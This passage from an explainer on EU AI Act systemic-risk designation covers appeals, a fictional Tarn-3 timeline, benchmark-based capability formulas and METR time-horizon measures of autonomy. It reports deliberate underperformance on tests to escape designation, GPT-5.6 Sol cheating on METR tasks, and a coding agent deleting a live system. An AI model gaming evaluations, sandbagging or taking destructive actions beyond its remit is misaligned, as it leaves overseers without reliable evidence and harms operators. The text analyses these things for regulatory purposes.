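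The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the acceptance, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII. For example, a provider might show that its model is well behind the frontier, then face designation a year later, after retraining has closed most of the gap and thousands of businesses have adopted the model.

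### Going to court or asking for reassessment

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It has two months from receiving the decision, plus ten days the court's rules add for distance. It could argue that the Commission misread the equivalence test, denied it a proper hearing or gave inadequate reasons. Challenging the technical assessment is harder, because EU courts usually overturn such assessments only for manifest errors. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the court. The duties stay in force during the case unless the court suspends them. Either side can appeal the judgment to the Court of Justice on points of law.

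Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and it sends the request through EU SEND, the Commission's secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess the designation. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

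Suppose the Commission counted 14,000 business users when the true number was 9,000. That error existed on the day of the decision, so it isn't a new reason for reassessment, and the provider has to raise it in court. The deadline for going to court passes before the provider can request a reassessment. If the count was correct but the number later fell to 9,000, reassessment is the right route. It is also the right route when newer models have overtaken the designated one. This is probably the most promising argument, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve.

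### An invented example

Tarn, a fictional company, releases a model called Tarn-3 in November 2026. Training the model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so Tarn has no duty to notify the Commission. Tarn-3 does well on long software tasks, and 14,000 businesses in the EU register to use it.

- **1 March 2027:** The scientific panel votes by 34 of its 60 members to issue an alert. It cites both grounds in Article 90(1) and describes how the model could help with cyberattacks.
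- **12 March:** Within its two weeks, the AI Office informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, and the Commission requests information from Tarn.
- **9 April:** Tarn supplies its compute estimate, parameter count and user numbers.
- **May and June:** After consulting the Board, the AI Office evaluates the model with two experts from the panel. It finds the model close to the frontier.
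- **5 July:** The Commission sends Tarn a draft decision and allows four weeks for a response, more than the minimum of ten working days.
- **2 August:** Tarn replies that its model still trails the best ones on most benchmarks.
- **20 September:** The Commission designates Tarn-3 and informs Tarn the same day. The duties in Article 55 begin, and the Commission adds the model to its list.
- **30 November:** Tarn's time for going to court runs out. It has decided not to sue.
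- **20 March 2028:** Tarn can request a reassessment for the first time. It does so, with results showing that a dozen newer models are now well ahead.
- **12 June:** The Commission completes its reassessment and keeps the designation because Tarn-3 has gained many more business users. Tarn can ask again from 12 December.

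## How can the range of tasks a model performs be measured?

In the invented Tarn-3 case, the AI Office tested the model and found it close to the frontier. The Commission hasn't adopted a method for making that judgment. Point (e) of Annex XIII refers to benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks a model can do without additional training and its adaptability to new ones. The most developed proposals for measuring these are in 2025 studies by outside experts. One study combines a model's scores on four well-known benchmarks into a single number and compares it with a reference model's. This can still show that a model is well behind the frontier, but it can't reliably separate the best models because they now do so well on all four benchmarks. Another measures the difficulty of the questions a model can answer, which works better for strong models. Neither directly tests how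 well a model learns a new task.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, managed the experts' work from September 2024 to June 2025 in close collaboration with the AI Office. It announced six studies in October 2025. The studies give their authors' opinions and are not Commission policy.

### Why a simple count of tasks doesn't work

The number of tasks a model performs depends on how one divides them up. Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, describes a test with 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. Doing well on it could count as performing one task, 14 tasks or 12,000. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* that the choice of what counts as a task also determines what counts as a wide range of tasks. The studies therefore test a model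 on a varied sample of tasks and infer its general ability from the results, rather than counting the tasks it can perform.

### One score from four benchmarks

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, rely on the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to extract what the scores had in common. Their procedure has four steps:

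1. **Standardise the scores.** For each benchmark, subtract the average score of the 33 models and divide by a measure of how widely the scores vary. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale.
2. **Find the first principal component.** This is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.
3. **Score the new model** with the same averages, scales and weights.
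4. **Compare it with a reference model** that the regulator considers borderline.

Because the averages, scales and weights stay fixed, the first three steps reduce to one formula, with each benchmark score as a fraction between 0 and 1:

Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. The last number sets the average score of the 33 models to zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the study, scores 0.99. A hypothetical model with the results below would score 7.57 − 5.25, or about 2.32.

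| Benchmark | Content | Model's result | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Graduate-level questions in 14 subjects | 0.75 | 2.60 | 1.95 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 very hard science questions | 0.60 | 3.27 | 1.96 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 difficult competition problems | 0.80 | 2.30 | 1.84 |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | 0.92 | 1.98 | 1.82 |

The invented model scores far above GPT-4o and would count as having high-impact capabilities. If the regulator chose OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference instead, the threshold would be 2.79 and the same model would fall below it. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest that o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the choice to the regulator, who would then have to answer the hardest legal question, which models are "the most advanced",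 when selecting a reference model.

The first component explains 69 percent of the variation in the scores, and the four benchmarks have almost equal influence on it. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also offer a simpler version, an average that weights each benchmark at about a quarter. The invented model would average 0.77 and GPT-4o 0.64. The average would lose little accuracy, and the Commission would probably find it easier to explain to a provider or a court.

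The ranking of models is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four benchmarks, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order). But cases near the threshold can still be uncertain. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and about three more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have raised it to GPT-4o's score.

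The data also contain errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last with a score of −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed with 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, which can't be right. The weights depend on all 33 models, so such errors also affect the formula. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

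### Screening, updates and deliberate underperformance

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimums are 40 and 45 percent. Only models that pass this stage take the remaining benchmarks and get an overall score. In the full proposal, those benchmarks include two tests of models working as agents. The percentages are illustrative, but they work well on the study's own data. If missing either second-stage minimum ends the testing, the first two stages remove 22 of the 33 models and none that scored above GPT-4o.

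Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. As the threshold rises, some models will drop below it. An update could therefore give a designated provider the new reason it needs to request a reassessment.

A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties has an incentive to do badly. It could train its model to fail particular tests, or run the tests in a way that hides what the model can do. The study proposes several safeguards:

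- exact instructions for each test, such as letting the model reason step by step, giving it no worked examples and, for three of the four benchmarks, averaging three runs;
- a ban on training with the test questions, which the regulator would enforce through statistical checks and whistleblowers;
- hidden test questions, which the regulator could use to check the public results;
- a rule that the regulator's own result takes precedence if it gets a much better score with the methods the provider claims to have used.

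Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect concern for reputation to discourage deliberate underperformance, because customers may take a low score to mean a poor model. This argument was more convincing when developers still competed on these four benchmarks. Evidence that developers have reported scores honestly doesn't settle whether a provider trying to avoid designation would do so, because those developers wanted high scores and this provider would want low ones. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found that most matched closely.

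Low scores can also be accidental, as with DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI notes that a model can do worse than random guessing if it formats its answers incorrectly. The Commission should therefore check how a model failed before treating a low score as evidence of low capability.

### What happens when models reach the ceiling

A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a score of 4.90, and the best models are now close to it. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 96.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 95.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On MMLU-Pro, the best result Artificial Analysis lists is 89.8 percent, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a November 2025 model. OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 95.2 and 97.0 percent on the other two benchmarks in the study's data from early 2025.

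Together, these four best results would give a score of 4.34, which leaves 0.56 points for all further progress. By comparison, o3-mini scored 2.11 points more than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released less than a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by about two questions on GPQA-diamond, worth 0.03 points.

Researchers call this problem saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score any model has reached. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the gap chance could produce, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks.

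Hobbhahn and colleagues foresaw saturation and proposed replacing a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its maximum. This rule would replace benchmarks too late. The leading models are still almost four points below 100 percent on GPQA-diamond, but Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its overall index in September because it was saturated. Some of the questions that models still get wrong may be unanswerable or have wrong answer keys. The study would let the regulator lower the maximum to allow for this, but the regulator would first have to work out how many questions are faulty.

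The formula is now more useful for ruling out designation than for supporting it. A model that scores 2.32 is clearly behind the frontier in late 2026, but one that scores 4.2 may be at the frontier, or may be good at exam questions and far behind on harder work. If the Commission designated a model based on a score of 4.2, the provider could respond with results from tests on which the leading models still score differently.

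GDP.pdf, which asks models to combine evidence from long professional documents, is one such test. Artificial Analysis reported scores of 33.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But newer tests may not meet the study's other conditions. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public so that providers can test their own models, and suggest limiting spending to about $1,000 and labor to three days of one person's work. Artificial Analysis, however, now gives private test sets 40 percent of the weight in its index to make cheating harder. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping questions private made little difference to saturation, although only eight of their 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated.

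Another solution is to put many benchmarks of different difficulty on one open-ended scale, as Epoch AI does in its capabilities index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on that index in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. That is a clear difference between two models that would both score near the top of the four-benchmark formula. A scale without a maximum suits the legal standard better because that standard rises with the frontier.

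Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. Under Recital 111, in the text from Mishcon de Reya, benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The formula was a reasonable measure of capabilities in early 2025. It covers generality less well because all four benchmarks consist of short, self-contained problems. It also doesn't measure risk directly.

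### Measuring ability by difficulty

Burden and colleagues designed their framework to decide whether a model is general-purpose, but parts of it would also help designate systemic-risk models. They object to averaging accuracy across benchmarks because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Instead, they rate each question by how much it demands of particular abilities.

They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, which two of them had earlier helped derive from a theory of human intelligence. They select four of these: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A language model then uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question requires. The resulting test set, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), has more than 16,000 questions.

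A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. If a model answers 90 percent of reasoning questions correctly at level 3, 70 percent at level 4, 50 percent at level 5 and 20 percent at level 6, its reasoning level is 5. At each level, the calculation leaves out questions that require a higher level of any other ability, so a model's reasoning level doesn't fall because a question was also hard to read.

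The regulator then has to combine the results. An ordinary average allows strengths to make up for weaknesses, while a harmonic mean penalises a weak ability heavily. A model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would have an ordinary average of 4.0 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. The regulator could instead require a minimum level in, say, three of the four abilities. The type of average made little difference for the models that Burden and colleagues tested, because each model's abilities were fairly even. OpenAI's o1, for example, had an ordinary average of 5.33 and a harmonic mean of 5.19.

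The ordinary averages of some other models were:

| Model | Average level |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (14 billion parameters) | 4.13 |
| o1-mini | 4.44 |

The distilled model is the most relevant to Annex XIII. It scored higher than GPT-4o and a Llama model with 29 times as many parameters, which supports the concern that distillation can produce strong models that a size or compute test would miss. Which models qualify also depends heavily on the exact threshold. Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as a level that would include GPT-4o, but its average of 3.90 falls just short.

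This scale has no fixed maximum, since evaluators can add harder questions and keep the old levels. They would need to add them regularly, because the method requires questions that the best models get wrong about half the time. The levels have no everyday meaning yet. Burden and colleagues suggest matching them to human performance, so that only one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. Checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 people, so the researchers would estimate the higher levels from results at the lower ones.

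When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission could use the framework to compare the model with the most advanced ones on each ability. Unlike a single score, this would show where the model fell short. The Commission would still have to decide how large a shortfall is compatible with "equivalent" capabilities.

### Can safety benchmarks fill the gap?

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model less capable than the most advanced ones can still be dangerous, for example by helping with cyberattacks. He proposes classifying models by a combination of general capabilities and harmful tendencies, which safety benchmarks would measure. Every model would undergo cheap tests of capability, manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold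 or intended for high-risk fields would also undergo more expensive tests, for example on biological weapons.

Vanschoren concedes that safety benchmarks are still immature and don't cover every risk. He thinks the cybersecurity tests are fairly mature but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

It is also legally unclear whether the proposal would require a model to have both high capabilities and harmful tendencies, or only one. If it required both, it would resemble the stricter test of Hacker and colleagues. If harmful tendencies alone were enough, it would go beyond the Act's definition of systemic risk.

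Many safety benchmarks also measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model with strong safeguards would do well on them but could still belong in the systemic-risk class. Tests of what a model could do with its safeguards removed would be better evidence for designation. Refusal tests are more useful after designation, when the provider has to show that it has reduced the risk.

### How could adaptability be tested?

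None of the four benchmarks in the formula tests learning. The testing instructions give the model no worked examples, which rules out one simple form of learning. One ability in the ADeLe framework includes learning from examples and instructions, but a model's level still depends on its answers to a fixed set of questions, not on how much it improves.

Burden and colleagues also train a second model to predict which new questions the first will answer correctly. Given one question the first model got right and one it got wrong, this predictor would rate the former as more likely to be answered correctly at least 85 percent of the time. It shows whether a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks is predictable, but that performance could be predictably poor. According to Artificial Analysis, IFBench checks whether models can follow 58 unfamiliar kinds of constraint on their output. This is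 closer to measuring whether a model can learn new tasks, although following new instructions is only part of that ability.

A more direct test would measure performance before and after teaching. Evaluators could invent a small programming language, keep it private, and set problems in it, first without any explanation and then with a manual and five worked examples. Suppose model A improves from 4 to 70 percent, and model B from 40 to 75 percent. B has the higher final score, but it may have already known similar languages. Measured by the share of remaining points gained, A is the better learner, with 66 of 96 points (69 percent) compared with B's 35 of 60 (58 percent).

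The evaluators would need several such tests in unrelated areas, since Annex XIII refers to new and distinct tasks. They would also have to replace each test once its content became public, because later models could have learned it during training.

The Commission could also reasonably consider how much a model improves with fine-tuning, because point (e) applies the words "without additional training" to the number of tasks but not to adaptability. It could give each model the same 1,000 examples of an unfamiliar task and the same compute budget, then compare the gains. Anyone can run this test on a model whose weights are public. For a closed model, the evaluators would need the provider's fine-tuning service or access to the weights.

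## What does a model's level of autonomy mean, and how can it be measured?

A model's level of autonomy is how far it can pursue a goal through many steps without human direction. Question-and-answer benchmarks don't measure this, because each question needs only one answer. Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider autonomy and access to tools. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, states that such factors "can be decisive" in a designation. But the Act doesn't define autonomy for models, and how independently a model works depends on the product it is used in. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. This measure separates weak models from strong ones, but estimates for the strongest models are now too uncertain to settle a close case.

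### What the Commission has said about agents

"Decisive" is a strong word for autonomy, which is one part of one criterion and not a separate ground for designation. The Commission may mean that autonomy could settle a case when the other evidence is inconclusive.

The same page describes the Commission's views on agents as "only preliminary at this stage". According to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, first shared them in 2025. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked for clarification, warning that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do autonomously. According to the page, the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are together sufficient to cover agents. The Commission has since updated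 the page with the dates from the 2026 amendments, but it has not changed the sentence on designation or the caveat that its views are preliminary.

There is no known guidance on measuring autonomy under Annex XIII. The AI Office has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents, so a method may follow. None of the six expert studies for the Joint Research Centre focuses mainly on autonomy or tools. The closest they come is a pair of agent tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose but leave out of their four-benchmark formula. These are parts of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

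### Why autonomy is hard to attribute to a model

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, for example to run a program, and the scaffold carries it out and sends back the result. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or spending. The same model can therefore be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

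According to slides on agents and EU law from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, the scaffold and its settings contribute tool access, memory, a planning loop, permissions and guardrails. On this analysis, agents are "systems by design". Recital 12 of the Act also describes autonomy as a property of systems, which have some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. Annex XIII applies the same idea to models, which can't operate until someone builds a system around them.

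Suppose Tarn, the fictional company from the earlier example, offers Tarn-3 only in a chat window with web search, where it can't finish any task that involves running code. The AI Office connects the model to a computer, tries several scaffolds and finds that it completes six-hour programming tasks half the time. Most of Tarn's business customers have connected it to their email to draft replies, which an employee approves. The model's autonomy could be low, high or moderate, depending on which of these facts the Commission uses.

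Judging the model as shipped has some support in the Annex, which refers to the tools the model "has access to". This approach is also easy to check, and it holds the provider responsible only for what it sells. But a provider could lower its model's apparent autonomy by leaving tools out and letting customers add them later. The approach also works badly for downloadable models, which often come with no tools.

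Testing the model under strong elicitation means trying to get its best performance, with good tools, a suitable scaffold and a generous budget. This fits the start of point (e), which is about evaluating the model's capabilities, and a provider can't affect the result by changing its product. But the result also depends on the evaluators' skill. If they spent a month improving the scaffold for Tarn-3 and an afternoon on the leading model, the comparison would be unfair. They would need to put similar effort into both, or use each model's best published scaffold.

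The Commission could instead look at how customers typically use the model. This would best show the model's current effect on the market, and so its "impact" under Article 51. But customers hold much of the evidence, and their use can change even if the model doesn't. If Tarn's customers stopped approving each email, for example, the model's autonomy in this sense would immediately rise.

Strong elicitation is the best basis for a finding about a model's capabilities, while typical use is better evidence of its impact. Testing the model as shipped in the provider's own product mostly shows the minimum it can do.

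### Whose tools count?

If the Commission tests for capabilities, it can separate a model's ability to use tools from its access to them, which depends on whoever builds the product. The ability comes largely from training. A model that reliably chooses the right tool, writes a valid request and recovers from errors will do so even with tools its provider never saw.

The Commission could easily count tools that the provider supplies, such as web search or a space for running code. Tools that customers add are harder to count, but there are good reasons to include at least the foreseeable ones. In its guidelines, the Commission already asks providers that try to rebut the compute presumption which tools they expect their models to use. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes reasonably foreseeable harm. Connections to a company's databases, for example, are foreseeable if the provider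 documents how to make them.

Ignoring the tools that customers connect to a model would also leave a gap. A company that connects a model to a payment system does not become the model's provider, because it hasn't retrained the model. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that only model providers must deal with the misuse of agents for purposes such as cyberattacks, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. They mean the duties that apply to providers of systemic-risk models. If an agent runs on a model outside that class, nobody in the chain has those duties.

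But a provider can't foresee everything. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an Amazon coding agent, Kiro, that deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. The damage depended on the agent having permission to delete the system, which a test of the model alone wouldn't have revealed. The Commission could reasonably count common types of tools, such as browsers, terminals and email, and leave out an individual customer's unusual or careless permissions.

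### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks and 12 models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and times them on each task. It uses the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an estimate if it has no reliable times.

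METR then connects the model to a scaffold, which it selects and adjusts using a small separate set of tasks. The model attempts each of the main tasks six times, and software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a human. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

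An invented curve shows how to read the result:

p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

In the formula p = 1/(1 + t/h), p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person would need for it, and h is the model's 50 percent horizon. If h is four hours, the model has an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task, since 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Its chance is 50 percent on a four-hour task and 20 percent on a 16-hour task. It is 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less.

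METR's real curves have the same general shape, but their steepness varies by model. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Its 50 percent horizon was about five and a half times as long as its 80 percent horizon, compared with four times as long in the invented example.

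The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people, not the time the model works alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

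The method's main advantage for the Commission is that it tests what Annex XIII seems to mean by autonomy, because the model has to choose its own steps, use tools and recover from mistakes without help. METR's choice of scaffold is also a form of strong elicitation.

### How reliable are the latest results?

Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

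The estimates have become less precise as they have grown, because there are too few hard tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. METR (2026) acknowledged the shortage of hard tasks in January when it released a larger set, and since May it has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

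Cheating causes even larger differences. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The lower figure is the better measure of useful work. But a model that finds its own way around a test's rules is also showing autonomy, so the Commission would have reason to consider the cheating as well as the score.

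An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but individual horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

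Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

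These problems affect comparisons between models less than they affect the number of hours itself. If METR overestimated the human times, it would overestimate the horizons of both the candidate and the leading model, and most of the error would cancel out. Article 51 requires only a comparison, so the Commission could run both models on the same tasks, with the same budget and rules on cheating. If it measured a horizon of 10 hours for the candidate and 40 for the leader, the candidate would be two doublings behind, or about seven months at the recent rate. But the comparison would fail if the tasks were too easy to separate the two models.

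The Commission should also check who controlled the published evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). For the Claude evaluation, METR had ten business days of access and used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. It was studying how much the model would speed up AI research and did not aim to check any company's or regulator's threshold.

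### Do test results carry over to real work?

METR's tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can usually check. METR warns that most jobs are messier, and that agents score much worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

The November update included work that requires more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

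Epoch AI's staff tested six models on work from their own jobs. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard the staff expect of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November instalment of its published data on how its own researchers use agents, examines where the agents' performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a trained model. Assigning the agents a single level of autonomy would not show this difference between tasks.

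Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses the same data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam estimated the models' 80 percent horizons on METR's scale and found them 33 times longer than in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than in Google's. One of his comparisons implies that OpenAI's agents were 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

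That is consistent with the 46 percent success rate on much longer tasks, and it suggests that success in real work starts falling early but falls slowly as tasks get longer. Naam's ratios are rough because he inferred the METR figures from a general capabilities index. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. The gap matters more for some risks than for others, because a company that wants to replace an employee needs reliability, while an attacker who can try a hundred targets may need only a few successes.

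### Scales of autonomy

Other scales describe an agent's autonomy in words. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator makes the decisions and calls on the agent for help. An approver is involved only when the agent needs permission, and an observer can only watch the agent and stop it. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can be at the lowest level.

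Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define six levels of autonomy in *Levels of AGI* (2023): no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater capability makes higher levels possible, but that a higher level is not the right choice for every task.

On both scales, Tarn-3's level would depend on the product it is used in. The scales are useful for describing those products, but they can't give the model a single level for Annex XIII unless the Commission also chooses a product to judge. The Commission could instead use the highest level at which the model works acceptably, but this would again require a performance test.

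The available measures record three different things: what a model can do, what people permit it to do, and what it does in use.

| Measure | What it records | Use in a designation |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Ability, with a chosen scaffold | Comparing the model with the most advanced ones |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five levels | Permission: the role left to the user | Describing products built on the model |
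| Morris and colleagues' six levels | Permission, within the limits of ability | The same |
| OpenAI's data on internal agents | Behaviour in real work, including human help | Checking whether test results carry over |

Evidence about behaviour needs careful interpretation because people intervene in an agent's work for different reasons. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that took four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. An intervention is clear evidence of limited ability only if someone rescued an agent that was stuck. The person may instead have answered a question about what they wanted, or changed their mind.

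Running time is also a poor measure of autonomy. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that operate independently for "minutes or hours", but an agent may take three hours over a task either because the work is difficult or because the agent is slow.

### Two meanings of scalability

Annex XIII lists scalability alongside autonomy. Scalability can mean running many copies of a model or getting better results by giving the model more computing power during use. A model can be scalable in one sense but not the other.

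Running many copies of a model increases the amount of work it can do. A small model that fits on one chip can be highly scalable in this sense even if it is only moderately capable. To measure scalability, the Commission could estimate how many copies could run on a given budget and how many tasks they would complete per day. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its researchers often ran several agent sessions at once. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI had not shown that a 3.1-fold increase in agent running time produced a proportional increase in science. The company's computing resources had also grown, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase in experiments came from agents.

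Running many copies of a model helps most when the work splits into separate parts. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand copies could solve them in an hour, but they couldn't necessarily solve one problem that required a thousand hours of connected work. Copies therefore increase a model's reach and potential for harm more than its time horizon.

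A model can do better on a single task when it is given more computing power during use, for example to reason for longer or try several approaches. Suppose model A completes 30 percent of a set of tasks with a budget of $1 per task, 45 percent with $10 and 60 percent with $100. Model B completes 40, 42 and 43 percent. B does better at $1, but A is more scalable and does better at $10 and $100. The Commission would need to test at several budgets, because a low-budget test could miss what a well-funded user could achieve.

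Repeated attempts combine the two meanings. If a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a task and each attempt is independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 67 percent of the time. Repetition helps only if someone can recognise the right result, and attempts are rarely independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, so repetition could not have raised its success rate on them much above two-thirds.

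### Autonomy in the Code of Practice

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider has to assess the model's autonomy. The European Commission refers to several provisions of the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

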